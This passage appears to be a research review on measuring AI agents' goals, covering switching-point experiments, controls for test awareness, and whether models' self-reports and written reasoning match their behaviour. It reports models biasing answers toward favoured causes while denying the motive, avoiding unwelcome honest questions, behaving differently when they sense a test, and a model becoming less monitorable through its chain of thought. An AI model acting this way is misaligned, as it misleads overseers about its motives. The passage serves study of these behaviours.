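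The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Larger differences in utility didn't raise this rate, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays. Adding an appeal to make a strong effort produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so the models could have written better entries and the judges could tell the difference. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced the better entry 61.2% of the time.

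These results seriously undermine the use of pairwise choices to measure goal strength. In the terms of the animal tests, the models had clear preferences but didn't work harder for what they preferred. Entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no cause attached, so the models did respond to some promised consequences, and disbelief that the sponsor would pay probably doesn't explain the results. The models may have learned to avoid helping with harm without learning to work harder for good causes. They may also treat good work as something they owe the user whatever the prize, in which case the experiment would miss a preference that affects other decisions.

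Combining different kinds of test can reduce dependence on any one format. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines ten established choice tests, because no single test can identify all the preferences in its model, and compares the results with behaviour in strategic games.

### Finding a switching point

A simple protocol can combine the best features of these experiments. Suppose an agent is halfway through sorting a company's invoices when a researcher offers it points to abandon the task. The researcher makes 100 copies of the agent's context for each offer and changes only the number of points. In separate runs with no task to abandon, the researcher has already confirmed that the agent chooses more points over fewer. The data here are invented.

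| Points offered to leave | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with the task | 98% | 88% | 50% | 12% | 2% |
| Stays when a manager will read the result | nearly 100% | 98% | 88% | 50% | 12% |

In the first row, the switching point is 2 points. To find the slope, the researcher converts each percentage to log-odds. Staying in 88% of runs means odds of about 7.3 to 1, and the logarithm of 7.3 is about 2. At 50% the log-odds are 0, and at 12% they are about −2. Each extra point therefore lowers the log-odds by 2, and the whole row fits

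P(stay) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(2 − m)))

where m is the number of points offered. An agent with the same switching point but a slope of 0.5 would stay in 73% of runs when offered nothing and 27% when offered 4 points. Its goal would be worth just as many points, but its choices would be much noisier.

In the second row, the agent learns that a manager will read the finished work. The switching point moves to 3 and the slope stays at 2, so this supporting incentive is worth 1 point to the agent. With no points on offer, the two conditions look almost the same.

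With 100 independent runs per offer, the researcher can estimate the first switching point to within about 0.14 points. The researcher could also measure persistence by making the same offers near the start and the end of a long task. If the switching point fell from 2 to 1, the goal's strength, measured in points, would have halved. These numbers can't be compared directly between agents that may value points differently.

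### Controls

Several other processes could produce a similar curve or shift it. Each one predicts something that a further set of runs can check.

| Possible problem | Extra runs | Result that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Offer no points, and make the task easier or harder | The agent leaves the harder task more often with nothing to gain |
| Belief | Let the agent see past offers paid or broken, or change its evidence about the chance of finishing | The switching point moves although the task and the offer are the same |
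| Repetitive loops | Cancel the task, or offer a very large number of points | The agent continues anyway |
| Imitation of context | Replace the history with equivalent work that shows more staying or more leaving | The switching point follows the examples |
| Unclear instructions | State plainly whether the agent may leave, in several wordings | The curve jumps or flattens, or changes between wordings that mean the same |
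| Awareness of being tested | Put the same choice in a more ordinary setting, without obvious signs of a test | The switching point differs between the two settings |

Recording mistakes separately from choices helps control for ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models* (2024), an interim research report, tested older models as managers who had to choose profitable projects within a budget. GPT-3.5 Turbo made more than five errors per run, mostly by exceeding the budget, while GPT-4o made fewer than one, so much of the difference in profit reflected competence. GPT-4o did badly mainly where the most profitable choices were illegal or went against company values, which suggests a competing incentive.

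As in the shutdown experiments, clarifying an instruction can also give the agent a new incentive. A neutral line, such as "you may accept or decline the offer", is less likely to push the agent towards either option. The researcher can also ask a separate copy of the agent what the instructions permit, so that the question doesn't influence the tested agent's choice.

Test awareness is the hardest of these problems to rule out. A prompt that offers points to abandon a task looks like an experiment, and a capable model may choose whatever it predicts the experimenter wants to see. A more natural version would replace the points with a second job of adjustable value, such as a request from a colleague that can be made more or less urgent. But this changes the incentive as well as the setting, so the researcher would first need to match the value of the two offers. If the agent still switches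 tasks at different values in the two versions, the result from the more natural one is probably the better guide to how it will behave in use.

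## Do agents' reports about their goals match what they do?

Asking an agent what it wants takes one question instead of the hundreds of runs needed to measure a switching point. How reliable the answer is depends on how the agent produced it.

### Where a self-report comes from

An agent can answer a question about its goals by reading its context. It can repeat an instruction such as "maximise profit", and if the context contains its earlier actions, it can describe those as any observer could. The share-trading agents' stated goals mostly matched their trades, but the agents could see those trades when they answered, so they may have answered this way.

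When an agent reports its goals, it can be repeating what training taught it to say. Models learn from a lot of text about AI assistants, and many can describe themselves as honest and helpful regardless of how they tend to act.

An agent's report about its goals might instead depend on its dispositions. In that case, changing those dispositions would change the report, even if nothing in the agent's context revealed the change. Researchers call this introspection or behavioural self-awareness.

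To find out which is happening, a researcher could train two copies of a model on examples of choices that never describe the preference behind them. Copy A's examples always favour accuracy over speed, and copy B's always favour speed. The researcher then gives each copy an instruction that emphasises accuracy or speed, and asks it which of the two it tends to favour when they conflict.

| Source of the report | Copy A, told "accuracy" | Copy A, told "speed" | Copy B, told "accuracy" | Copy B, told "speed" |
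|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Accuracy | Speed | Accuracy | Speed |
| Stock answer from earlier training | Accuracy | Accuracy | Accuracy | Accuracy |
| Own dispositions | Accuracy | Accuracy | Speed | Speed |

The last row assumes that the new training affects the copies' actual choices more than the instruction does, which the researcher would have to check. The copies must not see any of their own choices before they answer. The researcher should also ask the copies what AI agents in general favour. If copy B reports that all agents favour speed, the training may only have made it more likely to say "speed".

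### Ratings of motivation

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate how motivated they were to do tasks, on a scale up to 100. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. The 1,305 tasks ranged from explaining code to counting to a billion. The ratings were not arbitrary, since a model's two ratings of the same task had an average correlation of 0.88, and the category of task accounted for 68% of the variation.

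The models also did the tasks, and another model graded their work. Motivation ratings given beforehand correlated 0.33 with overall quality, 0.31 with apparent effort and 0.18 with length, so they account for about 11% of the variation in quality. Ratings given afterwards had higher correlations (0.41, 0.44 and 0.30), but by then each model had its own answer in its context and could have judged its motivation from that.

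In a separate experiment, researchers asked the models to choose one of two tasks and do it, but stopped them once they had chosen. All five models tended to choose the task they had rated higher in another session. If the published coefficients are per rating point, the model with the weakest tendency would choose the higher-rated task about 69% of the time when the ratings were 50 points apart.

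Nahum and colleagues then added a sentence before each task, such as a promise of $1,000 or a claim that the work was meaningless. Discouraging sentences lowered the model's ratings of its own motivation and made its work shorter and worse. Encouraging sentences raised the ratings but had mixed effects on the work. One discouraging sentence included the words "there is no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to do less, so a model that simply followed instructions might respond the same way.

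Differences between the tasks may also explain the correlation with quality. No model can count to a billion in one answer, so the task's impossibility could cause both a low rating and an incomplete answer. Comparing tasks of the same kind that the model is equally able to do would help rule this out.

The models' motivation ratings look more like a learned way of talking about appealing activities than reports of what the models are disposed to do. For 60 of the tasks, the ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with how motivated 162 survey respondents thought a typical person would be, and 0.39 with how motivated they thought an AI system would be. The models also reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they can't do.

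A learned association can affect what a model does as well as what it says. A model that associates repetitive work with reluctance might give it a low rating and also stop early. Nahum and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they have motivation, not that motivation exists as an internal state. Their results support using the ratings as rough predictors of these models' behaviour. A model's ratings would show that it has special knowledge of itself only if they predicted its behaviour better than another model's ratings did, and Nahum and colleagues don't report that comparison.

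### Dispositions that the training data never named

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) used a design much like the one with copies A and B. They fine-tuned models (trained them further) on a narrow set of examples that showed a behaviour without describing it, then asked the models to describe themselves. A model trained to prefer gambles, for instance, called itself risk-seeking.

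*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments with openly released Gemma and Qwen models.

| What the model learned to do | Example question | Answers that matched the training |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a risky large reward over a smaller certain one | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% |
| Write code with security flaws | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 82% |
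| Get someone to say a particular word without saying it first | Which word do you want the user to say? | 72% for "ring", 68% for "spring" |

The models' reports about themselves were specific to what each model had learned. Bozoukov and colleagues tested something close to whether any fine-tuning might make a model describe itself strangely. They found a direction in each model's activations that reproduced the effect of the fine-tuning. When they added the direction from the gambling experiment to a model and asked about its code, it gave the "insecure" kind of answer only 18–22% of the time. The reverse test, which used the direction from the code experiment and asked about gambling, gave 10–11%.

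The model did worst on the word game, where about three in ten answers did not match. In this game, it has to report a hidden aim that it pursues over several turns, and such an aim is closer to a goal than a taste for gambling is.

One direction can produce these reports, which also supports a simpler explanation. A push towards the idea of risk could make a model both choose gambles and answer "risk", without using any information about its own dispositions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) instead takes a similar result as a sign of an introspective mechanism. The report is accurate under either explanation, but under the simpler one it could become wrong if later training changed the model's choices without changing the associations that produce its answer.

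An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, described in the same paper, is harder to explain this way. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing their own choices. They couldn't have worked out random numbers from general knowledge about AI assistants, and a single association couldn't easily account for several of them.

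In all of these experiments, researchers had just trained the disposition into the model. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) instead tested how well nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, could predict tendencies they already had. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each exam subject. A model scored well if it predicted higher rates for the subjects where it gave way more often. The table gives average correlations across nine evaluations.

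| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, shown part of its own record | 0.19 |
| A different model shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", shown the same questions | 0.28 |
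| Other models on themselves, shown the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behavior no better than asking it about AI agents in general. But on evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. The newest models' self-reports were not significantly more accurate than those of the smaller models, though the data don't rule out a small improvement.

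These results are compatible with those of Betley, Bao and colleagues. The correlations measure whether a model can correctly report which situations make it more likely to behave a certain way. A model could fail at this and still correctly report that it generally tends to gamble. But someone who relies on an agent's report usually needs to know how the agent will behave in a particular situation.

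### Stated and revealed preferences

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) defines a model's stated preferences as the principles it gives in answer to general questions, and its revealed preferences as the patterns in its decisions about concrete scenarios. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that decisions about a runaway trolley are still hypothetical. In their experiments, 20 models chose between real tasks and then had to start on the one they chose.

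The models usually preferred smaller amounts of tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures, than of creative ones, such as writing metaphors. This tendency was stronger in more capable models. The models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The fitted scores imply that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. A model could describe itself as honest and still have this preference, because it can avoid a question without lying.

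Stated preferences seem to predict behaviour better when the behaviour closely resembles the question used to elicit them. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) had five unnamed frontier models compare 72 entities that a user might donate to. The resulting rankings correlated strongly with the models' advice on where to donate (0.94 to 0.98), which is unsurprising because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The rankings also correlated with how often the models refused to give advice (0.57 to 0.83).

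Two models answered reading questions slightly better when correct answers would earn money for an entity they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. On complex agent tasks, the researchers found no effect. This fits Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models didn't write better competition entries for causes they preferred. But *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploratory experiment in which agents put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, so stated preferences can affect what agents do as well as what they advise.

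Models can also misstate how they balance their aims. Suppose a model says that missing a disease is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. If it can only diagnose the disease or rule it out, it should diagnose the disease whenever the probability is above 1/11, or about 9%. If it does so only above 33%, it is acting as though a missed disease were twice as bad as a false alarm.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison with four models, which could also defer the decision as a third option. The costs the models stated for the task in general predicted 24–58% of their decisions, while costs inferred from their choices explained 61–82%. The inferred costs had an advantage because the researchers appear to have fitted them to the same decisions. Even so, the costs stated by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning predicted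 only 24% of its decisions, less than the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that stated preferences agreed much better with forced choices when models could give a neutral answer to the general question, because this removed weak preferences. When models could also stay neutral in the concrete scenarios, many nearly always gave neutral answers, and the correlation fell to about zero or below. A low correlation can therefore mean that a model avoided choosing rather than acted against its stated values.

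### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Many models reason in writing before they act, and this chain of thought can reveal a motive that nobody asked about. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well a reader can detect what they need to know from the reasoning. Reasoning can look faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out an important factor.

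In tests, models often leave out what influenced their answers. Researchers often put a hint in a question and check whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. Newer models often ignore such hints, so Betley, Treutlein and colleagues looked for the influence of a model's own values instead.

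In one task, a user asks for the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that a donation will go to a good cause if the estimate is above some threshold and to a bad cause if it is lower. Another version reverses the rule. Since the number of spots doesn't depend on the rule, a consistent difference between the estimates in the two versions shows that the donation influenced them.

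Most models showed some bias, but they described it differently. Claude Opus 4.6 needed an estimate under 40 million to help the good cause. A summary of its reasoning shows it starting at 54 million and revising down to 36 million while insisting that it was being honest. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B openly wrote that it should aim for a number that helped the cause. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results don't rank the models fairly, but they show that a model can deny a motive evident in its answers. In the Claude example, the direction of the revisions is better evidence of motive than the model's stated intentions.

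Written reasoning can still affect what a model does, as it did when gpt-oss-20b moved through mazes. The reasoning can therefore help produce an action while leaving out why the model favoured that action.

Evidence from models' chains of thought may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the model card calls the decrease "substantial". OpenAI cautions that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to avoid monitoring. OpenAI's other evaluations suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

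Astra also uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more computation before it writes anything. Safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) mainly worried that other companies would take the approach further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

Lower monitorability mostly makes an agent's silence about a motive weaker evidence that the motive is absent. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent is acting on a hidden motive, and the agent's reasoning doesn't mention it. If agents with that motive mention it 80% of the time, and agents without it never do, the probability falls to about 17%. If agents with the motive mention it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 44%. A clear admission would be strong evidence of the motive in both cases.

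### When does a report add evidence?

An agent's report about its goals is most useful if it predicts behaviour that neither the agent nor the researcher has seen yet. For example, a researcher could ask an agent how many points it would take for it to leave each of 20 tasks, then measure its actual switching points in separate runs. The agent's answers would add evidence only if they improved on predictions based on other models' switching points. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, predictions by models that had seen the exact questions barely passed a similar test. After accounting for other models' behaviour, the predictions had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour.

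An agent's report about its goals should stay the same when the question is reworded, the options are reordered, or a neutral option is added. A report that changes with the wording is poor evidence of the agent's goals. Even a stable report can be a stock answer. The self-reports in *Strangers to Themselves* were consistent across repeated questions but revealed little about the individual model.

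Measuring a model's activations may provide another way to check its reports. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* identifies a direction in the activations of two models that tracks which tasks they prefer, even as prompts change those preferences. If a prompt changed both a model's choices and its activations along this direction, but not its report, the report would probably be a stock answer.

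Finally, an agent's report about its goals is better evidence if developers haven't trained the agent to give it. Suppose half of agents have a strong commitment to accuracy and half have a weak one, and that 80% of the first group say they put accuracy first, compared with 30% of the second. An agent that says this has a 73% chance of having a strong commitment. If developers then trained every agent to say it, and the figures rose to 95% and 90%, that chance would fall to 51%.

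The same problem can affect tests of whether reports follow changes in behaviour. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning. The models described themselves as more harmful after the fine-tuning and less harmful after further training had made them safer, although the shifts were weaker in models fine-tuned on code. If the further training included examples of an assistant describing itself as safe, the later reports could have improved even if the behaviour had not. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict their own behaviour. The training improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they used to act.
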